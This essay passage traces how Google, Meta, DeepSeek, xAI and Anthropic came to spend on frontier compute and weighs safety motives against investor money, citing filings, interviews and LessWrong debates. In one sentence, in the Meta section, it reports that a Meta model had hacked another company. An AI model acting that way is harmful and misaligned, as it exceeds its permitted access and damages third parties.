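Google's hesitation was more obvious with products. Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started building a chatbot called Meena as a side project. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, his team wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA and trained with more data and compute. He and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and later asked for a public demo. Google ran experiments but didn't allow the demo. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked the two men to stay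 but didn't promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company.

Inside Google, worries about AI safety were about bias, accuracy and offensive output. The company had written its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drones. In late 2020 it parted on bad terms with Timnit Gebru, an ethics researcher who had written about the risks of large language models. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 and decided against it, according to Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient and was causing arguments about it internally. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. Some of these concerns are serious, but none is the fear that AI might kill everyone.

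Current and former employees said that these episodes had also made executives wary that a public demo could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022. Shazeer similarly told Business Insider (2023) that large companies worry about launching a product that can say anything, and weigh "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain from it".

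A company with no safety concern would make the same kind of cost–benefit calculation. In the notation used earlier, Google would have hesitated even if λ were zero, because for a company with a valuable existing business, V(C) has to include the damage that a new product might do to the old one. A start-up has no old product to damage. Gizmodo reported that Pichai and Dean made this comparison to staff in December 2022, when employees asked whether Google was losing out to less cautious rivals.

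At that meeting, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Pichai and Dean still said that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. The same month, Google's management declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology.

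Bard still invented facts, as LaMDA had. Google said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard, even if imperfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots. This suggests that competition had lowered its standard for release. Google kept some of its earlier caution, though. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that the head of the Bard project told staff in March that Bard was "not search". That distinction also suited the commercial interests of Google, which depends on search advertising.

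Google combined Brain and DeepMind into one lab in April 2023. Alphabet's capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly servers and data centres) rose a little later, from $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2023 to $13 billion in the same quarter of 2024, according to the NZ Herald.

Google's hesitation about releasing models is relevant to the premise about compute, because a company that won't sell a chatbot has little reason to spend billions on training a better one. Brin mentioned Google's failures on release and compute together. He had already said at a conference in September 2024 that Google had been "too timid to deploy" language models (Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*).

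### Meta's late start

Meta had long wanted a frontier lab. It reportedly offered about $800 million for DeepMind in 2013, more than Google paid. It had a respected research group and a large stock of chips, and it had not been founded out of concern about the dangers of AI. But its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, didn't believe that scaling up language models would lead to general intelligence, and Mark Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality. In May 2022, Meta's researchers released OPT, a model the same size as GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier.

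Unlike OpenAI, Meta then let other people download its models. It released the first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and from Llama 2 onwards most companies could use the models commercially. This spread capability well beyond Meta. By 2024 it was normal for Chinese companies to copy Llama's design and build applications on it, according to an interviewer quoted in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. DeepSeek's founder, however, thought the design was already two generations behind the best. Meta's first model at frontier scale was probably Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters.

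Meta reported capital expenditure of $39.2 billion for 2024 and $72.2 billion for 2025, and it planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. That would be nearly four times as much in two years. (Not all of it is for frontier models, since Meta also uses its data centres to choose what people see on Instagram and to place advertisements.)

The largest increases came after Llama 4 did badly in the spring of 2025. Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work around a new superintelligence lab. He brought in Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14.3 billion deal, and in an internal memo he named 11 top researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Fortune (2025) reported. There were rumours of offers worth $100 million. Meta had already bought plenty of chips, and it was now paying for people whom other labs had trained. Two of those labs were founded partly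 out of concern about safety.

Zuckerberg at first made little claim to a higher purpose. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) compared his plans for superintelligence, which involved smart glasses that help people be better friends, with the grander ambitions of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and called his mission "strangely small". A year later he sounded more like the others. Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) covers an essay he published days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026), he wanted superintelligence distributed "widely" instead of centralised, and he defended Meta's spending on infrastructure as a means to that end.

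This concern about control may be sincere, but it is poor evidence of why Meta began to spend, because it came two years after the spending took off and serves the company's interests. Platformer pointed out that Zuckerberg also asked for legal protection for distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. That protection would let Meta benefit from its competitors' research. Commercial competition adequately explains Meta's behaviour in 2024 and 2025.

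### The fear of spending too little

Executives at both companies have explained their spending in almost the same words. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked Pichai whether the industry was about to overbuild. He answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He reasoned that spare servers would last a long time and could be used across all of Google's products. In Paris in February 2025, a week after Google announced plans to spend about $75 billion that year, he said that "the biggest risk could be missing out" (Baystreet.ca's *Google CEO says biggest risk in AI is 'missing out'*).

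Zuckerberg thought Meta risked more by building too slowly than by overspending. In a September 2025 podcast quoted in *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025), he said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate. But if superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built for five, he said, the company would be badly placed for the most important technology in history. He thought a crash in AI investment was quite possible but wanted to spend anyway, and said the danger for a company like Meta was probably "in not being aggressive enough" (Sherwood News).

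It is worth asking what someone has to believe for this to make sense. Let p be the probability that superintelligence comes early, W the money that Meta wastes if it builds fast and superintelligence comes late, and L what Meta loses if it builds slowly and superintelligence comes early. Building fast is the better bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × W

If W is $200 billion and p is one half, L has to exceed $200 billion. If p is 10%, L has to exceed $1.8 trillion, which was close to the value of the whole company at the time. But Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would survive even if AI failed to deliver, and he presented superintelligence as a source of new products, not as something Meta needed to exist. So he probably thought that early superintelligence was fairly likely. Justifying the spending took a strong belief about the technology, which few people at Meta seem to have held in 2020.

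Pichai's argument about spare servers concerns W. Google wastes much less if it's wrong, provided it can move idle chips to search, YouTube or its cloud customers. A lab with no other business can't do this, and Zuckerberg said that OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on investors' willingness to keep paying. Rich companies should therefore be bolder than start-ups once they believe in AI. They were slower before 2022 because they didn't yet believe in it, or had other things to protect.

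Neither man included the risk of catastrophe in his reasoning. When Zuckerberg imagined superintelligence arriving in three years, he focused on whether Meta would be in position for it. Both were speaking publicly, to investors or people who write for investors, and had good reason to make huge spending sound prudent. Executives are also unlikely to bring up human extinction on an earnings call. But the companies then spent the money, which makes the statements more credible than most corporate language.

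They also had doubts about returns, even at the height of the boom. Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that the industry can "overshoot" and that no company would be immune if a bubble burst, as Quartz reported. By July 2026 he could claim that the spending was paying off. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year and search revenue 17%. Google had feared that chatbots would destroy the search business it was protecting, but they had not yet done so.

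### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

DeepSeek comes closest to the lab described in the funding thesis, one unworried about safety. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer. ChinaTalk observed that DeepSeek's mission statement has nothing about safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. The statement is only about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity.

High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, bought chips early. In an interview with 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, he said the company went from one graphics card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. To reach 10,000, High-Flyer began building a supercomputer in 2021 with about that many Nvidia A100 chips, at a cost of a billion yuan, or roughly $155 million. Microsoft had given OpenAI the same number of chips, of an older type, to train GPT-3. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the United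 States restricted exports of advanced chips to China and more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

High-Flyer appears to have bought compute without hesitation. Liang said that researchers have an endless thirst for compute and that High-Flyer consciously deployed as much as it could. He denied that the chips were for trading, which would have needed only a few cards. When the interviewer asked for a business case, he said there probably wasn't one, and compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play.

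People around Liang hesitated. One of his business partners, quoted in Fortune (2025), remembered a nerdy man with a terrible haircut talking about a 10,000-chip cluster and said, "We didn't take him seriously." Venture capitalists were also reluctant, because they wanted products and a way to get their money out. Liang didn't need to convince any of them. He holds 99% of the voting rights in High-Flyer, according to Baptista, although it is unclear how much the fund has put into DeepSeek.

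Liang may also have had more practical motives than curiosity for DeepSeek. Chinese regulators had been putting pressure on funds like High-Flyer, and Fortune (2025) described the fund's move into AGI in April 2023 partly as a way to align itself with the government's priorities. Liang was also recruiting researchers when he told a journalist about his curiosity, and talking about it could help attract them. But regulatory pressure explains the founding of DeepSeek in 2023 better than it explains his purchase of the chips in 2021, when buying them still looked eccentric.

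Liang said he was so confident because OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 had made it clear that progress would take a lot of compute. So even in the case that best supports the view that funding drives labs to go faster, the reason to spend on compute came from OpenAI. Liang started hiring for the language-model team in late 2022, after ChatGPT became popular.

In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang said "Money has never been the problem for us" and blamed export bans on advanced chips for holding DeepSeek back. He argued that more investment doesn't equal more innovation, since otherwise big firms would already have monopolised innovation. DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise capital, and it was making a small profit at its very low prices.

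Two years later that was no longer the whole truth. In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside round, including 20 billion from Liang himself. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* described this as reversing a years-long policy under pressure from well-funded Chinese rivals. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported on minutes of an investor meeting, which neither Liang nor the company had confirmed as authentic. In the minutes, Liang blamed export controls for the gap with the United States, but he also said that China invests less capital. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them only weeks old. According to the minutes, it could not have afforded to train a model as large as the biggest American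 ones even if it had spent the whole round on compute.

So the 2024 remark was probably true of the models DeepSeek was building then, but frontier models later came to cost more than a hedge fund could pay. Liang's attitude to money seems to have changed less than his need for it. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended a second round worth at least 10 billion yuan in July, partly because Liang was annoyed that his comments to earlier investors had appeared online. A founder desperate for capital wouldn't do that, but DeepSeek was already preparing to sell shares to the public, so he may have expected to get the money later on better terms.

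### xAI

xAI is a different kind of test, because its founder does worry about AI. Elon Musk, who had helped to start OpenAI partly out of distrust of Google, registered xAI in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced the company in July and argued that an AI that was as curious as possible would find humanity interesting and want to keep it around.

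Little in xAI's later record looks like hesitation. In 2024 it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in only 122 days, then set about doubling the number. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world. It published no report on safety tests with the release, though most of its competitors do so for new models. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a short report in August.

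Musk's worry in early 2023 was at least partly about the opinions that other companies' AI expressed. According to a Fox Business headline at the time, he was looking to build an alternative to ChatGPT to combat "woke AI". This is almost purely a concern about who controls AI, and it gives a founder little reason to slow down. Musk also had an obvious commercial interest, since OpenAI had just become one of the most valuable start-ups in the world without him. It is hard to say how much each motive contributed. For the funding thesis, though, xAI mainly shows that a worried founder can buy compute as fast as anyone, so we can infer very little from speed alone about whether a lab is worried.

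### What the companies hesitated over

| Company | Start of frontier-scale spending | Trigger | Earlier source of hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Large training runs from 2021; one joint effort from 2023 | GPT-3, then ChatGPT | Doubts about scaling, reputation, search revenue |
| High-Flyer and DeepSeek | Chips in 2021; the lab in 2023 | GPT-3, then ChatGPT | Little at first; later chips and capital |
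| Meta | 2024, with a much larger effort from 2025 | Probably ChatGPT, then Llama 4's failure | Doubts about scaling, other priorities |
| xAI | 2024 | ChatGPT and distrust of OpenAI | Little |

The dates are approximate because there is no agreed threshold for "frontier scale", and what prompted Meta is inferred from the timing. But all four companies moved after OpenAI had shown results. For Google and DeepMind, people who made or influenced the decisions have said explicitly that they underrated scaling before GPT-3, or that GPT-3 convinced them. The order of events alone would be weaker evidence, since chips were getting cheaper for everyone and several companies might have reached the same decision at about the same time.

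The second premise is false for the years before 2020, but much closer to the truth for 2025. In the earlier period, Google and Meta had no mission to prevent catastrophe and could have paid for GPT-3 many times over, but didn't build it. By 2025, both companies were spending sums that would have seemed absurd five years earlier, and their leaders said publicly that they were more afraid of buying too little compute than too much. The boom years are therefore a poor guide to how companies without safety concerns behaved earlier.

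The premise holds if it means only that an unworried lab doesn't hesitate *on safety grounds*. That is true almost by definition, and it fits Google and Meta reasonably well if "safety" means preventing catastrophe. But read this way, the premise no longer supports the conclusion that money explains the acceleration, because a company that doesn't fear AI can still choose not to spend on compute. Liang is the only person discussed here who had no safety mission and bought compute early without a commercial plan. He could do so because he already believed in scaling and nobody at his fund could outvote him. In most large companies, people who believed in scaling had to persuade executives who didn't, and before GPT-3 they had very little evidence to offer.

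## Did safety concern or investor money put Anthropic at the frontier?

Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3, and in 2021 they started their own company, so they didn't have to persuade sceptical executives that scaling worked. By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI. The company is a good test of whether safety concern or investor money drives labs to go faster, because few people doubt that its founders worried about catastrophe, and it has raised enormous sums from investors who mostly didn't share that worry.

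### Why the founders left OpenAI

The group left after a bitter dispute with OpenAI's leaders, partly over the early commercial release of GPT-3. Dario Amodei reportedly felt that Sam Altman had misled him about the release. Amodei has since said that the people who left believed models would keep improving with more compute, but that scaling alone would not make them safe. This is his later recollection, and he now runs a competitor, but the scaling-law paper records at least the first belief.

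The company explained its reasoning most fully in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). A major reason for its existence, it wrote, was that safety researchers need to work on frontier systems, for four reasons:

- The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods, such as debate between AI systems, work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
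- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can prove it.

None of this explains why the founders left OpenAI, where they already had the largest language model in the world to study. They lacked an employer they trusted to put safety first, and Anthropic said that the research needs an institution that can "both work with large models and prioritize safety". So they seem to have founded Anthropic partly because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders, and partly because they feared the technology. Musk and Altman had a stronger form of the same concern about who controls AI when they started OpenAI to counter Google.

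The other half of the theory was that a lab near the frontier could influence others by showing that safety methods work in real products, giving governments evidence of danger, and pushing competitors to match its precautions. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The idea has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies on responsible scaling within months of Anthropic's in 2023. But the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI summit that autumn, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.

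### Why the theory needs so much money

A lab that wants to be near the frontier has to keep up with its competitors' spending. If the cost of the best model tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a lab content to be a year behind would pay a third of the frontier price, and a lab two years behind would pay a ninth. But each lab's bill would still triple every year, so accepting a longer delay would cut the bill once without stopping its growth.

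The argument from safety to capital then goes like this:

1. Safety researchers need models close to the best.
2. Such models cost more every year, so the lab needs more money every year to stay equally close.
3. Donors can't pay for this for long, so the money has to come from investors and customers.
4. Investors want growth and customers want the best model available, so the lab has to sell models that compete with the best.
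5. Competitors respond by spending more, and the cost in step 2 rises again.

Anthropic wrote that it had to avoid accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". It also said that it might prefer AI progress to take centuries, but had to prepare for the faster progress it expected.

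Step 1 is the most doubtful. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* calls it the "capability-enabled safety hypothesis" and reports critics' reply that it gives people an excuse to build powerful AI for profit and status. The critics also think that capability and safety are uncorrelated. Paul Christiano's trouble with weak language models is evidence against that, but it doesn't show that a lab needs the best ones. An early description of Anthropic's plan required only models "reasonably close to state of the art". How much money the lab needs depends on how close its models must be, which the theory doesn't specify.

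### Money from worried people

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, in May 2021. The lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has funded work on AI risk for many years. Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Holden Karnofsky, who directed much of Moskovitz's giving, had advised him to do so. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

The next round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. About $500 million of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which received non-voting shares and collapsed that November. So before ChatGPT's release, well over two thirds of Anthropic's funding came from people who said they feared advanced AI. On its face, this strongly supports the safety explanation, since people worried about AI were funding researchers who shared that worry to build frontier models.

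Tallinn disputed that reading in a 2025 reply to the essay that had called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". He wrote that the founders could have set up the company just as easily without him and Moskovitz, and could have raised the same sum from ordinary investors, perhaps at a better valuation. As he understood it, they didn't want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in the initial strategy. He added that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative scenarios venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI.

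If he is right, ordinary investors would have funded anyone with this team's record, so safety-minded investors didn't supply anything scarce. That supports the funding thesis about capital. But Tallinn is defending his own decision, which has also made him a great deal of money, and his comparison relies on companies that mostly raised their money later, when investors were much keener on language models. In 2021 Anthropic had no product and had said it wanted to do safety research. Ordinary investors would probably still have put $124 million into the people who built GPT-3, but it is less clear that they would have paid $500 million for non-voting shares a year later.

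His argument also concerns only the investors. Venture capitalists could have replaced Tallinn's money, but they couldn't have given seven researchers a reason to leave OpenAI together. Without their worry about safety, most of them might well have stayed at OpenAI, which had a bigger computer and a $1 billion partner. They might also have quarrelled with Altman about something else, or left to get rich, as founders of other companies did. Tallinn's account doesn't show whether they would have. If the founders did accept a lower valuation to keep venture capital out, they gave up some money for a non-commercial reason.

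Tallinn conceded that naming "aligned" investors may have helped the company recruit, though he wasn't sure. He also accepted that his critics were fair under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. If one investor refuses to fund an AI lab, another takes his place, but if all the investors who think like him refuse, their money may be hard to replace. Tallinn's example was Wei Dai, a cryptographer who declined to invest in Anthropic. Dai answered that he didn't rely on that theory, because he suspects that human decisions are barely linked in this way. He had mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans and becoming biased in its favour.

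Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He pointed out that this makes him wealthiest if AI moves fastest, which is also when his donations are most needed. This makes sense as a hedge, but it works only if his investment doesn't make rapid AI progress more likely.

### From donors to Amazon

After FTX collapsed, Anthropic turned to investors who were not especially worried about AI. Google bought a stake for about $300 million around the start of 2023. That April, TechCrunch published details of a presentation for Anthropic's third main funding round. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best at the time, which would take about 10^25 operations to train and cost a billion dollars over 18 months. It told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be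 too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Founders exaggerate in sales documents like this presentation, but it is still important evidence because it came only a month after the company publicly stated its theory. Anthropic worried publicly about accelerating AI while privately offering investors a chance to back the winner. Both positions could be sincere if the founders thought a safe outcome required them to win, but nothing in the private pitch would have deterred an investor who cared only about money.

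Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, and Google promised up to $2 billion the following month. Amazon added another $4 billion in November 2024. Late in 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia joined with a combined investment of more than $15 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Anthropic, for its part, agreed to buy tens of billions of dollars of capacity from Microsoft's cloud service. These investors sell chips or computing power. Much of the money they invest comes back to them as revenue, so they can profit from Anthropic even if its shares do poorly.

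In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without money from the Gulf states, which had easily $100 billion or more to invest. He had decided to seek some of it, although he had written the year before that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and he expected accusations of hypocrisy. He recognized that the hope of further investment gives investors "some soft power" even without formal control, and he worried that the largest sums might come only with conditions. He planned to see how much Anthropic could get without agreeing to any conditions, "and then hold firm if they ask".

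Amodei wrote this to his own employees, and it embarrassed him, so it deserves a lot of weight. It confirms steps 2 and 3 of the argument above. By 2025 the aim of staying at the frontier was fixed, and he was prepared to compromise other principles to pay for it. We can't tell from it whether he still wanted to be there for the sake of safety.

### Customers take over

Until the end of 2024, investors paid for nearly everything. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing (its S-1) gave total revenue for 2023 to 2025 as $5.0 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). About $4.6 billion of that came in 2025, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* on the Greek business site newmoney. That leaves roughly $400 million for 2023 and 2024, a small fraction of what Amazon alone had promised. Anthropic's models first matched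 or beat the best public ones in March 2024, so the company reached the frontier on investors' money, most of which by then came from companies without a safety mission.

Revenue then grew extremely fast. Companies like to quote run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied up to a year. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026) gives this series:

| Date | Run-rate revenue |
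|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| Early in the second quarter of 2026 | $30 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion |

Run-rate overstates a growing company's annual revenue. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run-rate was about twice the revenue it had earned that year. The S-1 left run-rate blank, but the company's quarterly revenue supports the series well. Kahawatungu reports $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $46 billion. Third-quarter revenue was about $16.96 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

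This changed what investors' money was for. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, and in the second quarter it made its first operating profit in at least six quarters. (Its reported loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year was mostly an accounting effect, because notes that convert into shares became more expensive as the company's value rose.) In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. If his numbers are right, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of investors' money, in addition to what customers paid, to reach the top of the industry.

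Anthropic needed less capital to reach the frontier than the headline sums suggest. About half of the $141 billion arrived in a single round in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. By then Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI on several measures. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) put the price at $83 a share. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and others bought $26 billion more privately.

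The new money is mostly for future compute. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more, although Kahawatungu counts only about $637 billion in the contracts that the S-1 lists by name. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one of them, with Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. A lab with bills this large needs its customers to keep buying, and customers have so far bought whichever model was best. Anthropic's share of the business market had reached 32% by late 2025, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 25% in two years. The Tech Portal credited the change largely to two Claude models that were good at writing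 code.

### What the founders kept

The founders have needed investors' money but have mostly kept votes from them. Bankman-Fried's shares had no votes, and neither do the shares that strategic partners hold today. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026), and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. This fits Tallinn's account that the founders didn't want investors to steer the company. It could also fit ordinary founders who like being in charge, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

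The founders also kept large stakes in the company. Amodei owns or controls 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and each of the other founders has more than 200 million shares. Nobody could have counted on such wealth in 2021, so it is weak evidence about why they started Anthropic. But the seven founders have the power to slow the company down, and their fortunes now depend on its growth.

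The S-1 contains a lot of language about the mission, but not much of it helps establish motive. The phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The document also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026), but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought the S-1 played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to sound normal.

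According to newmoney, the founders present their devotion to the mission as a competitive advantage because it helps them attract talented people, and they warn that drifting from it could damage the culture behind the company's success. Experienced researchers are scarce, so a lab that can recruit people who would refuse to work elsewhere has an advantage its competitors can't easily buy. If the founders are right, concern about safety continued to make Anthropic more capable long after its first investors had become unimportant.

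### The promise not to advance the frontier

Many people who supported Anthropic in its early years believed that it had promised not to push the frontier forward. After talking to Amodei, Moskovitz had the impression that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern spoke to Amodei at length in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and might train the best models in the world for its own safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first. One of the company's critics reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression.

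No published document contains a promise by Anthropic to avoid the frontier. The closest is in *Core views*, where Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish capability research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. Some employees later said that avoiding the frontier had been a priority for a while but never a commitment. One researcher remembered the strategy before he joined as vaguer, closer to thinking carefully about each release.

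For about a year, Anthropic's releases matched what Gwern had understood. Claude 2 could read longer documents than most of its competitors but was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Then in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Defenders replied that Opus was barely better than the year-old GPT-4 and did worse than a later version of GPT-4 on some tests, so OpenAI probably had something stronger in preparation. That was a reasonable defence of Opus, but it doesn't cover what followed. At the public offering in 2026, Amodei spoke of the talent that had "enabled us to build the most capable AI systems", in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI systems improve their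 successors, and the company will lose to its rivals if that fails.

Amodei probably did say something that a careful listener would take to mean that Anthropic did not intend to lead the field in public releases. Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people, and only Moskovitz had money at stake, but they came away with much the same understanding. However, both were recalling private conversations, and neither has produced a written commitment. The simplest explanation is that the plan was real in October 2022 and changed after ChatGPT came out a month later. The investor presentation of April 2023 is consistent with this, because a company that plans to sell to many industries and warns that the leaders will soon be out of reach has little reason to release only the second-best model. Anthropic has also loosened its written scaling policy since then. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan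 defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics object most to Anthropic's failure to announce the change. Some of its first investors and employees thought they were joining a project that would study the frontier without advancing it. They supplied money, labour and a good reputation when those were hardest to get. Some would have refused if they had known what the company would be doing by 2024. To that extent, safety concern did speed AI up, through the work and money of people who were trying to avoid that.

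### Does splitting a lab speed it up?

Even a careful Anthropic might have accelerated AI simply by existing. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration*, a question posted on LessWrong, sets out the argument. When one lab becomes two, people who used to cooperate start to compete. Both groups hurry, and both neglect safety in favour of capability, while safety researchers elsewhere go no faster than before. The post then lists five considerations on the other side:

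- The two labs may compete on safety as well, to attract staff or to prepare for regulation.
- Dividing a team makes its members less productive.
- Competition may speed up routine engineering but slow down the lucky discoveries that produce new methods.
- A competitor was going to appear anyway, so it is better to have a careful one.
- Competing labs stop publishing, which slows everyone else down.

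The second point is correct, but the effect is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a split leaves each lab with half the original compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, halving compute raises a model's error by only about 3.5%. Anthropic has said that the compute used in the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. At that rate, each lab would be less than four months behind where the undivided lab would have been. If compute triples each year, the delay is under eight months. A lab that doubles its budget makes up the whole difference.

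Anthropic very likely made total investment in AI larger than it would have been with only one company to invest in. Some of Amazon's and Google's money would have gone into AI anyway, and when chips are scarce, one lab's purchases leave fewer for others. But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, and Amazon had no comparable lab to back until Anthropic came along. Anthropic and OpenAI also raised their money separately, while Google's two labs had to share one budget.

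The point about openness counts in Anthropic's favour, since it has generally kept its capability research to itself. But this secrecy came late, because its founders had already published the scaling laws while at OpenAI. The first point also has some support, since competitors copied some of Anthropic's policies in 2023.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether Anthropic sped up the race. In a 2023 exchange, one critic estimated that Anthropic had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly by causing ChatGPT and GPT-4 to come out earlier. A defender of careful labs answered that with many companies in the race, one more makes little difference. The critic replied that there weren't many at the time. Google had not released anything comparable, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed. OpenAI reportedly rushed ChatGPT out partly because of rumours that Anthropic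 was about to release a chatbot. Anthropic was in fact holding Claude back, but this restraint did less to slow the race than it presumably hoped.

The defender had a better argument about how much an early release speeds up the field. Releasing a product three months early doesn't bring every later system forward by three months, because researchers would have kept working in the meantime with the money they already had. Early releases also alert governments sooner. But he admitted that he had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, and that he relaxed somewhat only after ChatGPT, when most of the harm one more lab could do had already been done. Anthropic's founders made their choice in 2021, when there were very few labs and an extra one mattered most.

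## How much later would today's systems have come without the safety-minded founders?

The critic's guess of three to five months applies only to Anthropic. Removing all the safety-minded founders, from DeepMind's onwards, is a much bigger change, and guesses about its effect range from months to decades. Most of these guesses are single sentences in online discussions, but the reasons behind them are useful, and data on training compute can test some of them.

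### The published guesses

Oliver Habryka, who had helped to rebuild LessWrong, made the remark Cowen quoted about a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He wrote it to colleagues in January 2023, and *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reproduces it to help explain the closure of a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk. Habryka believed the safety community had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a world without any of them, though he was quite uncertain, and he did not estimate the effect in years.

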